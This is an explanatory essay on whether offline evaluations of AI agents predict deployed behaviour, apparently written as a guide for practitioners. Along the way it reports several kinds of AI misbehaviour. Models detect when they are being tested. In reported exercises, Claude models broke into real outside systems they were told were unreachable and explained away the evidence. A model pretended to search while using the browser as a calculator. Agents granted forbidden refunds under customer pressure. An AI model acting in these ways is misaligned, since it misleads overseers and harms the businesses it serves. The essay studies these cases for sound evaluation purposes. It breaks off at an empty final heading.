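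*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model transcripts of both and asked it up to five questions about which was which. Their main measure is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

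These figures measure an ability that researchers drew out with questions, so they don't show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether it then acts differently. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore measures unprompted awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning or output. But the absence of such mentions is weak evidence that the model hasn't detected the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of six models and found that all six represented tests and real use differently in at least some layers.

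The refund team could use the same method by mixing test transcripts with real ones, removing the customers' personal details, and asking the model to sort them. If the model does this easily, its explanations will suggest which clues to remove. The team could also run the same tickets with and without an obvious clue and compare the scores to see whether the clue changes the agent's behavior. Some clues are hard to remove because the task itself suggests a test. The AISI case study points out that nobody currently uses these models in many of the dangerous situations worth testing, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test.

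An agent that mistakes real systems for a test can do more damage than one that mistakes a test for reality. In four cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic reported in 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems through an internet connection they had been told did not exist, and some explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

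### Replaying real conversations before release

If invented tickets differ from real ones in so many ways, a team can start from real ones instead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method called Deployment Simulation that does this for a new model:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information. Pick user messages at random, keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the old reply and everything after it.
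2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add them to the list.
4. Grade the replies for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

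The refund team could replay last month's conversations up to the point where a customer demands a late refund, and count how often the new version of the agent promises one that the policy forbids. The mix of requests, the typing mistakes and the anger would all be real.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4, it preregistered its scoring rules and its forecasts for 20 undesired behaviours, such as inventing tool results. OpenAI revised the forecasts after it had released the model and improved the simulation, but before anyone had looked at the outcomes.

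Across the releases studied, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly tenfold, with one exception. Williams and colleagues forecast that 1.7 in 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies would involve using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The actual rate was 35.2 in 100,000, about 21 times as high.

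A team deciding whether to ship may care more about whether a problem will grow or shrink. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13 (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where it found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the method was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16. The method does seem better, but by less than the percentages for the larger changes suggest.

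Deployment Simulation also had trouble beating a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was closer to the actual rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours and was no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially. Those cases matter most, but nobody knows before a release which ones they will be.

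Williams and colleagues separated the forecast error caused by using old conversations from the error caused by an imperfect copy of the production system. The imperfect copy caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used in ChatGPT. So for a change from one GPT-5 model to the next, differences in the surrounding software mattered more than changes in what people asked. This may not hold for a model much more capable than its predecessor, since users would soon ask it for different things.

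Replayed conversations also look real to the model. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and nearly 100% of items from traditional evaluations such as SWE-bench. It often relied on obvious clues in the traditional items, such as exam-style questions. However, GPT-5.2 had written both the earlier replies and the new ones in the replayed conversations, whereas before a release, a new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues found in *EvalDetectBench* that which model wrote a conversation affects how much it looks like a test, even after they regenerated the last nine messages. A team switching to another company's model should therefore repeat the check.

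### Simulated tools, and what replaying leaves out

Replaying past conversations is harder with agents because the next step may be an action. If the refund team lets an untested version continue last month's conversations with access to the live payment tool, that version will send real money to customers. OpenAI faced the same problem with coding agents, whose runs can include hundreds of tool calls, and used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses.

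That model needs a lot of help to produce convincing tool results. Using 120,000 coding runs by its own employees, OpenAI gave the tool simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to some live services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The refund team could do something similar with its payment logs and nightly database backups. The original run helps less when the new version acts differently, such as by looking up an order that the old version never opened.

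In the ChatGPT experiments, OpenAI simulated only one reply per conversation, because simulating more had not improved the forecasts in early trials. One reply is enough to catch a forbidden promise, but it can't show whether the customer accepts a refusal or whether the agent gives way at the third angry message. The method therefore doesn't replace tests that run a ticket to the end.

Replaying also requires recorded traffic. When OpenAI used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of its own recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The less accurate estimate is still useful to an outside auditor or to a shop that has not launched its agent.

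OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A shop would be able to measure only much more common behaviours. If the refund agent writes 50,000 messages a month and the team replays them all without seeing a certain failure, then by the 3/n rule that failure could still occur in up to about one in 17,000 messages, or three times a month.

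## Whether a higher score predicts a better deployed agent

The refund team's new version scored 92%, three points higher than the old version. The gain matters more than the score itself when the team decides whether to ship. If the test tickets are easier than real ones, both versions will score too high, but the better version may still come out ahead. Even when both scores are accurate for the test tickets, the gain can come from something that makes no difference to customers.

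An A/B test directly checks whether a gain is real by randomly assigning real users to the old or new version and comparing outcomes. These tests are slow and expose some users to the worse version. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a program at Meta in which each test takes seven days and a typical experiment settles only a handful of the comparisons that teams want. Teams would save a lot of time if changes in the offline score predicted the test results.

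### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. They often can't wait to see whether a drug prevents deaths, so they use a surrogate endpoint, which is a substitute they can measure sooner, such as blood pressure.

The best-known failure of a surrogate involves irregular heartbeats. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. But the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) points out that nobody knew whether suppressing them lowered the risk of death. CAST randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. According to *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), the trial included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate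 was sure to improve.

Journal Watch (1991) gives the final death count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The investigators had already stopped this part of the trial because of the deaths.

Extra heartbeats predicted well which patients would die, yet suppressing them led to more deaths. A correlation across patients doesn't show what will happen when a doctor intervenes. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reported that nonlethal events such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in the treatment and control groups, so only counting deaths revealed the harm. The cause of the extra deaths remained unknown.

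CAST proves that a plausible surrogate can fail, but it doesn't show that most do. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors later applied the result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. Researchers have to validate a surrogate separately for each kind of patient and treatment.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. The correlation between an agent's score and its correctness can therefore weaken when a team optimizes the score.

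Suppose the refund agent used to quote the refund policy mainly when it had looked up the right clause, so quotes usually accompanied correct refunds. The team's LLM judge therefore gives credit for quoting. An optimizer then finds that telling the agent to quote clause 4 in every reply raises the score. Correct and incorrect refunds now both come with a quote, so quoting no longer correlates with correctness, even though the judge hasn't changed.

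Scoring the agent on fresh tickets removes the winner's curse but not this problem, because the agent will quote clause 4 on those tickets too and get the same inflated score.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, so optimizing a score doesn't always destroy its correlation with deployed performance. If the only way to raise the score is to handle refunds correctly, optimizing it does no harm. How much of the correlation survives depends on the kinds of changes the team makes, so the team needs evidence from its own past changes.

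### Agreement with people is not enough

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out what that evidence must look like. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, separates four claims that a team might make about a test:

- **Output-level validity:** the grader's verdicts on individual outputs match people's verdicts. A team can check this with a sample of replies that both have labelled.
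- **Cross-system validity:** the test ranks different models in the same order as people do. The evidence is a comparison of benchmark scores with human preferences.
- **Unit-level surrogacy:** within one experiment, a change affects each user's outcome only through that user's score. Checking this requires a score and an outcome for the same users.
- **Trial-level surrogacy:** across many past changes, the change in the score predicts the change in the real outcome. The evidence is a record of past changes, each with both an evaluation and an A/B test.

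Teams usually check whether a score is accurate for individual outputs, or whether systems that score higher also do better in deployment. But the decision to ship a change depends on whether the change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome, which is called trial-level surrogacy. Suppose an LLM judge and a shop's staff agree on 95% of replies about whether the reply follows the refund policy. A new prompt makes more replies follow it, and both the judge's and the staff's ratings rise. If customers mostly write in again because their refunds take a week to arrive, the number of repeat contacts won't fall, even though the judge rated the replies correctly.

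Schultzberg proves that neither unit-level surrogacy nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other. A score can fully explain a change's effect within each experiment and still not predict whether the next change will help. Suppose the score measures how much detail a reply contains. One change adds detail about how to return a kettle, which helps customers. Another adds detail about legal terms, which drives them to phone the shop. In each experiment, the added detail accounts for the whole effect. But if half of past changes added the helpful kind of detail and half the harmful kind, knowing only that the next change adds detail gives the team a 50% chance of correctly predicting whether it will help.

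In Schultzberg's opposite case, every change moves the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, so the score predicts perfectly across changes. But each change affects the outcome directly rather than through the score, so among customers whose replies received the same score, those who got the new version still do better. The team can use this score to decide what to ship, even though it doesn't explain why customers benefit.

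With held-out tickets, a team can't normally check unit-level surrogacy at all, because no real customer receives the replies that the grader scores.

### A rule for shipping, testing or killing a change

Schultzberg uses trial-level surrogacy to build a rule for deciding whether to ship a change, reject it or send it to an A/B test. In the worked example, a support agent's score is the share of sampled replies that a judge marks as resolving the ticket correctly under the policy. The outcome is the share of tickets that the agent resolves with no transfer to a person and no repeat contact within seven days.

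The team accepts a 10% risk of shipping a change that doesn't improve the outcome. With Schultzberg's illustrative numbers, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Summarize the past changes. Their true effects on the score average +0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their true effects on the outcome average +0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared correlation between the two effects, R², is 0.6, which makes the correlation about 0.775.
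2. Allow for noise in the new measurement. The measured change in the score has a standard error of 1 point. Variances add, so the variance of measured changes is 2² + 1² = 5.
3. Predict the outcome. The covariance of score and outcome is 0.775 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.465, and dividing it by 5 gives a slope of 0.093. For a measured change of x points in the score, the predicted change in the outcome is 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5).
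4. Find the uncertainty in the prediction. The remaining variance is 0.3² − 0.465²/5, or about 0.047, so the standard deviation is about 0.216 points.
5. Apply the 10% limit. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The risk is therefore 10% when the prediction is 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points above zero.
6. Solve for x. The prediction reaches +0.277 when x is +2.94 and −0.277 when x is −3.02.

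The team ships changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points, rejects those that lower it by at least 3.02, and runs an A/B test on the rest. It ships 14% of changes and rejects 6% without an A/B test, so 80% still need one. The 10% risk applies to a change that just reaches the shipping threshold. The average risk over all shipped changes is about 5%.

A statistically significant gain in the score is not enough under this rule. A measured gain of 2 points is twice its standard error, which most people would accept as significant, but the formula still gives a 19% chance that the outcome doesn't improve. The significance test only checks whether the score really rose, while the rule also accounts for how loosely the outcome follows the score.

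The refund team's three-point gain would be just big enough if its standard error were 1 point, but the standard error is larger. With 200 tickets, it is about 1.2 points if the new version fixed six tickets and broke none, and 2.3 points if it fixed 14 and broke eight. If the team's past changes resembled those in the example, the shipping threshold would be about 3.3 points in the first case and 6.2 in the second. The gain is below both thresholds, so the team should run an A/B test.

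A more precise evaluation, or one whose scores were more closely related to the outcome, would settle more decisions. Halving the standard error to 0.5 points lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36, and raising R² to 0.9 lowers it to 1.85. If R² were only 0.3, the threshold would be 4.84.

These thresholds assume that the team knows the averages, variances and correlation exactly, but it must estimate them from past launches. Schultzberg simulated teams that aimed for a 5% risk. Among those with 100 past changes, 20% ended up with a rule whose risk exceeded 5%. With 400 past changes, the share fell to 6%. Few teams have run even 100 A/B tests on one agent.

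### How noise hides a real relationship

If a team plots past changes in the score against past changes in the outcome, the relationship will look weaker than it is, because both measurements contain noise. In Schultzberg's example, the true score changes have a variance of 4 and the measured ones a variance of 5, so 80% of the measured variation in scores is real. Each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points, equal to the standard deviation of the true outcome changes, so only half of the measured variation in outcomes is real.

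The R² that the team observes is the product of these two fractions and the true R²:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that saw an R² of 0.24 might abandon a useful test. It can correct the figure by subtracting the known noise variance. This reduces the variance of the changes in score from 5 to 4, and that of the changes in outcome from 0.18 to 0.09. Independent noise doesn't affect the covariance on average, so the corrected R² is 0.465²/(4 × 0.09), or about 0.6.

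The correction requires the errors in the two measurements to be independent. If the team scores the same conversations that it uses to measure the outcome, an unusually easy batch of customers will raise both measurements. When Schultzberg simulated errors with a correlation of 0.5, the corrected R² was 0.98 instead of 0.6. This made the shipping rule too lenient, and 11.6% of the changes shipped under it failed to improve the outcome, above the 10% limit.

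### A judge that is harder on the new version

Adding tickets reduces random noise but does not correct a biased judge. How much the bias matters depends on whether it affects both versions equally.

Suppose the old version gives good replies to 63% of tickets and the new version to 65%, a true gain of 2 points. The judge passes 90% of good replies (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of bad ones (its specificity). The old version's score is

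0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%.

If the judge is equally accurate for the new version, that version's score is

0.90 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 60.25%.

The measured gain is 1.7 points, smaller than the true gain but in the right direction. If the judge shrinks every change by the same proportion, R² stays the same and the rule still works.

Now suppose the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because it dislikes their style. The score becomes

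0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%.

A true gain of 2.0 points now appears as a loss of 0.25.

One known cause of such bias is self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour their own text. A team that switches its agent to another company's model may therefore see its score drop because of the judge's bias. The bias could also make a worse model look better.

The team can measure the bias by having people label replies from both versions, using the same criteria as the judge. It then calculates the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each version and corrects the scores. Labelling only the old version's replies would not reveal the bias. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between versions, a measured loss of 0.25 points could reflect a true change anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

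### Which past changes to learn from

Past changes are useful evidence only if the next change is of the same kind. Suppose a team makes equal numbers of prompt edits and model upgrades. The edits lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and the upgrades raise both by 3. Within each group, the score and the outcome vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The true R² is zero in each group but 0.81 when the team combines them. In the combined data, the score predicts the outcome only because it distinguishes edits from upgrades, which the team could already tell apart.

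Mixing kinds of change also weakens the guarantee on risk. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, R² was 0.72 for one kind of change and 0.02 for another. A rule fitted to both and applied to the second kind shipped changes that didn't help 10.6% of the time, against a limit of 5%. A team can avoid this by defining the kinds before looking at the results and fitting a separate rule for each, but only for differences it can see. When one change in five followed a hidden, weaker relationship, 26% of shipped changes failed to help, against a limit of 10%, even though the estimate of R² was nearly right.

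Most companies' records also cover a narrowed range of scores, because teams usually run A/B tests only on changes that first passed some offline check. The noise correction can then subtract more variation than is there. In one of Schultzberg's examples, it produces an R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6. A team that knows what its old check was can correct for its effect, but many checks were informal and nobody wrote them down.

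### Shipping on scores removes the evidence

Once the team follows the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes that move the score by between −3.02 and +2.94 points. It never measures the outcome of the changes it ships without a test, so it can't tell if such changes stop helping.

Leaving large gains untested is risky because Goodhart's law affects them most. If an optimizer finds a trick like quoting clause 4, the score may jump by five points with no benefit to customers, and the team will ship the change without a test. Its A/B tests on modest changes will look much as they always did.

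Schultzberg simulated such a break. Partway through, larger true score gains began to go with worse outcomes once they exceeded 2 points. The simulated company considered 150 changes in each period and shipped about 19 based on their scores alone. After the break, 31% of the shipped changes failed to help, or about six per period, although the rule was meant to limit this to 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

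The company did much better when it also A/B tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped untested. It then detected the break in 96% of simulations, with a median delay of 3.5 periods. The changes have to be chosen at random, because if staff pick the ones that look doubtful, the most impressive gains will go unchecked.

### Scores that predicted little

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data for 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise should have hidden only about a third of any relationship. Even after correcting for noise, R² was 0.023. The threshold for shipping was a gain of 134 points, which is impossible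 on a 100-point scale, so every change needed an A/B test under the rule.

The result is unsurprising, because a headline can attract clicks by hiding what the article is about. Schultzberg chose the mismatch between clarity and clicks deliberately, to show that a score can be precise without being useful. The result doesn't show that LLM judges can't predict clicks, because this judge wasn't prompted to predict them. A team that scores politeness and hopes for fewer repeat contacts could have the same mismatch.

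Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) covers a feature that suggests edits while a programmer types. The feature isn't an agent, since it doesn't carry out tasks through tools, but its developers also had to decide whether offline scores were a good guide to results in deployment, and they were trying to make the two match. They compared five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 completed A/B tests, which they split into two groups because the baseline changed partway through. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

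Some correlations suggested that a benchmark of simulated editing sessions measured something other than quality. Candidates with higher totals tended to show users more suggestions, and users dismissed more of them (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.60 in the two groups). The correlations with acceptances were much weaker (0.25 and 0.05). A team that tracked only the benchmark could have mistaken a model that made more suggestions for a better one. Another measure, how often the model suggested nothing, correlated weakly with the amount of suggested code that users kept, positively in one group and negatively in the other.

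The most promising benchmark replayed moments when users had accepted or rejected a past suggestion, and used a language model to judge what the new model suggested at those moments. A higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections correlated with fewer real dismissals in both groups (−0.71 and −0.45), but not with users keeping more of the suggested code.

These results are weak evidence against the benchmarks. With only eight to ten experiments in a group, even a fairly strong relationship can fail to reach significance. The developers had also used offline tests to choose which candidates to try, so the weakest never reached users. But the results don't justify skipping the A/B test.

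The final Copilot model also shows why an offline score for the model alone can't establish whether a deployed agent will be better. In its first A/B test, users dismissed 12.2% more suggestions than with the existing system and had kept 13.3% less suggested code after 30 seconds. In a second test, the same model, with the same offline scores, ran with four changes to the editor software, such as not showing an ignored suggestion again in a different form. Dismissals were then 10.1% lower than with the existing system, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

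### Scores that predicted outcomes

Li and colleagues report a much better record for Meta's conversational assistant. Their basic score comes from a classifier trained to predict whether a user will come back within six hours of a conversation. They run each candidate on a fixed set of about 4,800 conversation excerpts and compare its average score with the current model's. A formula fitted to past A/B tests then forecasts the change in engagement over seven days from this difference and three other inputs, including whether the candidate belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the current model.

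They froze the formula and applied it to 113 later comparisons from eight experiments. It predicted a definite rise or fall in engagement in 75 of them. Engagement moved significantly in the predicted direction in 58 of those and did not change significantly in the other 17, so no prediction had the wrong direction. Using the classifier's score without the formula gave 72 such predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 had the wrong direction.

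Nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between models in different capability tiers. In those comparisons, the classifier's score gave the wrong direction in 31 of 32 forecasts. The formula corrected this using results about tiers from past A/B tests, without which nobody would have known to reverse the score. In the 78 comparisons within one tier, neither method got a direction wrong. The formula made 25 correct forecasts there, while the classifier made 23. The plain score was therefore a moderately good guide to small changes such as prompt edits, but very misleading for a switch to a model in a different tier.

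Li and colleagues chose their analysis after the outcomes were known, although the forecasts predate the experiments. They also compared their method with five other offline evaluators that teams at Meta were using. On a shared set of 157 comparisons, their method scored 72.4% on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed effects. The best of the others scored 46.7% and the worst scored zero. The teams had presumably adopted those evaluators because they seemed sensible, which is a good reason to check an evaluator against real outcomes.

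*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case to the refund agent, an agent at the bank Nubank that answers customers asking where their new card is. LLM judges scored each version for faults such as failing to check the delivery data. Nubank then tried ten versions on real customers and compared them with a basic agent that could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a person.

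The two versions whose failure rates fell most offline, by 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points on a survey taken straight after the conversation. A version with little offline improvement had almost no gain. Even after tuning, the judges agreed with specialists' labels only 73% to 89% of the time on the four criteria with reported results. This case suggests that a score can be useful without high agreement with people, though high agreement doesn't guarantee that a score will predict outcomes.

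Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline evaluation reliably predicts the effect in production, which goes further than their evidence. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. They used the same judges to exclude weak versions, so nobody knows whether customers would have disliked those too. The successful versions also gained major abilities, such as ordering a replacement card without human help. Such a change is likely to improve almost any sensible measure, and its effect is easier to predict than which of two prompts will work better.

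The relationship between failure rates and customer satisfaction varied widely among Nubank's other agents. For an agent that helps customers with overdue loans, the judges' failure rate fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For one that explains credit limits, two of the failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The judges used different criteria for each agent, so a point doesn't mean the same thing in each case, and the bank couldn't use the card-delivery results to forecast how much a better score would raise satisfaction with its loan agent.

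Offline forecasts can also work for specific faults, as OpenAI found when it replayed old conversations to predict whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more common.

### When the outcome is also a proxy

Even a score that predicts the A/B test perfectly is useful only if the test measures the right outcome. Li and colleagues warn that engagement is not the same as users' welfare, since a person may return because the first answer didn't help. In Schultzberg's example, a customer who contacts the support agent again within a week counts as a failure, whereas Meta's classifier counts a user who returns within six hours as a success. A refund team that used Meta's measure could reward its agent for leaving problems unsolved.

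Nubank's main outcome is satisfaction, which can be high even when the agent has failed. A better outcome for the refund team would be the share of customers who received the right refund exactly once and did not have to write in again. The shop could get most of this from its payment and contact records, although a person may still have to work out the right refund.

An A/B test can also miss a serious fault. Microsoft staff trying out an early version of the Copilot model noticed that it sometimes wrote the right code but inserted it a line or more from where it belonged. Neither the offline benchmarks nor the A/B tests had detected this. The team responded with a benchmark of 19 cases covering important behaviours and past failures, and used it to reject bad versions early.

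Scores on those 19 cases had almost no correlation with how much suggested code users kept. Microsoft still found the cases useful, which is reasonable because they were meant to catch known faults. A score meant to replace an A/B test should meet the standard of trial-level surrogacy, but a test for a known fault doesn't have to. If a new version of the refund agent pays a customer twice, the team should fix it before release, even if double payments are too rare to affect any average.

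## What reading transcripts adds

Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an account of a talk by Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, describes how he tested a newer model on a set of data-analysis tasks and found that it beat its predecessor by nine points. The gain looked large enough to report to Anthropic's researchers as a real advance, but Buleandra read the transcripts first. The newer model tended to add a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps the number of rows a query returns, and the capped queries happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

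A larger held-out set or a stricter grader would not have revealed this. The newer model had not cheated, since limiting a query is often good practice, and its answers may all have been correct. Suppose the harness crashed whenever a query returned more than 10,000 rows. The older model would then have failed tasks it was able to do, and those failures would have been graded correctly. Anyone who deployed both models in that harness would also have seen the newer one do better. But a team that knew only the scores might have paid for the newer model when fixing the harness could have produced much of the same gain.

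### Why the route matters

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent's score until someone has analysed the transcripts. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. Two runs can reach the same outcome by different routes.
2. The route affects whether a success will happen again and whether the agent did harm along the way.
3. The score discards the route.
4. The transcript records it.

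If these are all true, transcripts contain information that matters for deployment and that the score leaves out.

An agent that takes many steps can reach the same result in different ways. Two runs of the refund agent might both pay the right customer £60, even though the agent looked up the price in one and took the customer's word for it in the other. Failures with the same score can differ too. Kirgis and colleagues compare two coding agents that both score zero, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of the project's code.

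Only some differences in route matter. The refund agent can greet the customer before or after it opens the order with no effect on the result. Taking the customer's word for the price does matter, because the next customer may remember it wrongly. A route can also be available in the test but not in the shop, such as reading leftover notes, which is why I disagree with people who say that "a win is a win" however the agent got there.

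A team can grade the agent's route as well as the outcome, for example by checking that the agent verified the customer's identity before it paid. The score then discards only the parts of the route that nobody thought to check. Nobody would have written a grader for LIMIT clauses. Buleandra noticed them without looking for them, which an automatic check can't do.

A transcript shows how the agent reached its result only to the extent that the harness logged it. Most harnesses log every message and tool call, which is enough to answer many questions, but some effects and some reasoning never appear in a log.

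The argument is therefore a good reason to read transcripts, but Kirgis and colleagues overstate it when they call log analysis "the only mechanism" for verifying that evaluations measure what they claim and predict behaviour in deployment. The maintainers who rejected patches that had passed their tests did so by reading the patches, not the transcripts. An A/B test can show, without anyone reading a transcript, that customers are worse off with a new agent. These methods are often better at showing that something is wrong than at explaining why, and a team needs the explanation to decide what to fix.

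### How to review transcripts

Reading a few transcripts without a plan is a good way to discover problems, but it doesn't show how common they are. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a more disciplined procedure for determining that.

The reviewer begins by choosing a question, because the question determines which errors are tolerable. If the refund team wants to find double payments, it can check each suspected case against the payment records, so false alarms do little harm and the search should miss as few cases as possible. If the team wants to estimate how often the agent misreads the policy, both false alarms and misses will distort the estimate.

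Next, the reviewer checks that the record is complete. An agent's instructions can come from the task, the harness and the company that provides the model, so reconstructing what the agent saw may take some work. Without the full instructions, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent broke a rule. The record should also include what the grader saw and how it reached its verdict.

The reviewer then writes a rubric, a procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour. It usually starts as a vague question and becomes more precise as the reviewer finds cases that are hard to classify. Suppose the refund team asks whether its agent gives in to pressure. In some transcripts the customer complains and gets a refund that the policy allowed anyway. In others the agent offers a forbidden refund before the customer has pushed for one. Neither counts as giving in to pressure, so the rubric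 must require that the policy forbids the refund, the customer presses for it, and the agent then agrees. Kirgis and colleagues use much the same conditions in their rubric for persuasion.

A language model can apply the finished rubric to thousands of transcripts, but people should first label some transcripts that were not used to write it. Like the tickets, these transcripts are held out because a rubric can be fit too closely to the examples used to write it. Comparing the model's labels with the human labels on these transcripts gives the model's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it flags).

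Finally, the reviewer compares the labels with the outcomes. If the agent tried a shortcut in 30 runs and failed all 30, the shortcut did not inflate its score. If a behaviour occurs in both passes and failures, the reviewer can compare success rates with and without it. Suppose the refund agent looked up the policy in 120 of its 200 runs and passed 114 of them (95%), and passed 70 of the other 80 (87.5%). Its success rate was 1.09 times as high when it looked up the policy. That doesn't prove that the lookup helps, because the agent may skip it mainly on confusing tickets, which it would have failed more often anyway. To find out, the team would have to make the agent look up the policy on every ticket and run the test again.

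### The airline tasks in τ-bench

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first asked whether the scores understated what the agents could do.

The researchers looked for suspicious tasks, which were those that agents passed less than 5% of the time or that stronger models failed relatively often. They used these tasks to develop a rubric. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read failed runs together with the airline's policy and the answer key. Under the rubric, the models could blame the benchmark only if the agent had obeyed the written policy and done what the customer reasonably wanted, and a fault in the task best explained the failure. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

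They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy. One of these required the agent to cancel a booking that did not qualify for cancellation, so an agent that correctly refused would fail. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, who in one case confused the direction of a flight. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

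The average pass^5 was 20.8% across all 50 tasks and 40.0% across the 25 sound ones. The average for the 25 faulty tasks must therefore have been 1.6%, which means agents almost never passed them consistently.

The doubled score is weak evidence that the removed tasks were faulty. Removing any 25 tasks with low pass rates would have raised the average, and low pass rates were one of the signs the researchers searched for. The contradictions between the answer key and the policy are much better evidence. The 40.0% score is also only partly corrected, because the rubric covered only failed runs and so could not identify tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Removing those tasks might lower the average.

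It was also hard to agree on which tasks were faulty. A team at Amazon had separately found 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which were on the researchers' list. The two groups gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, where chance would have produced about 25. The language models flagged more tasks than either group:

| Reader | Tasks flagged | On the researchers' list of 25 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
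| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |

These figures treat the researchers' list as correct, but some of Sonnet 4.5's apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion, since it agreed with Amazon's team on 41 tasks, as many as the two groups of people agreed on. However, the researchers made their final decisions after the models had labelled the tasks, which may have brought their list closer to the models' labels and raised the measured recall.

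The researchers then asked whether the scores showed how the agents would handle real customers, who often press for exceptions. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer was told to push for something the policy forbade. They used a language model to search these runs for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

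Two agents with equal scores can differ this much because every failure lowers the score by the same amount. One agent may fail by giving money away and another by leaving a legitimate request unfinished. If the refund agent's 16 failures were all unpaid refunds, customers would complain and the shop could pay them later. If they were all improper refunds, the shop might never find out, and customers could learn to ask for more.

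The fourfold difference is only a rough estimate, because it comes from 13 tasks, each run a handful of times, and Kirgis and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the model that labelled the runs. Even so, it gives a shop a reason, which the agents' scores did not, to test both agents with more insistent customers before choosing one.

### Refusals that counted as failures

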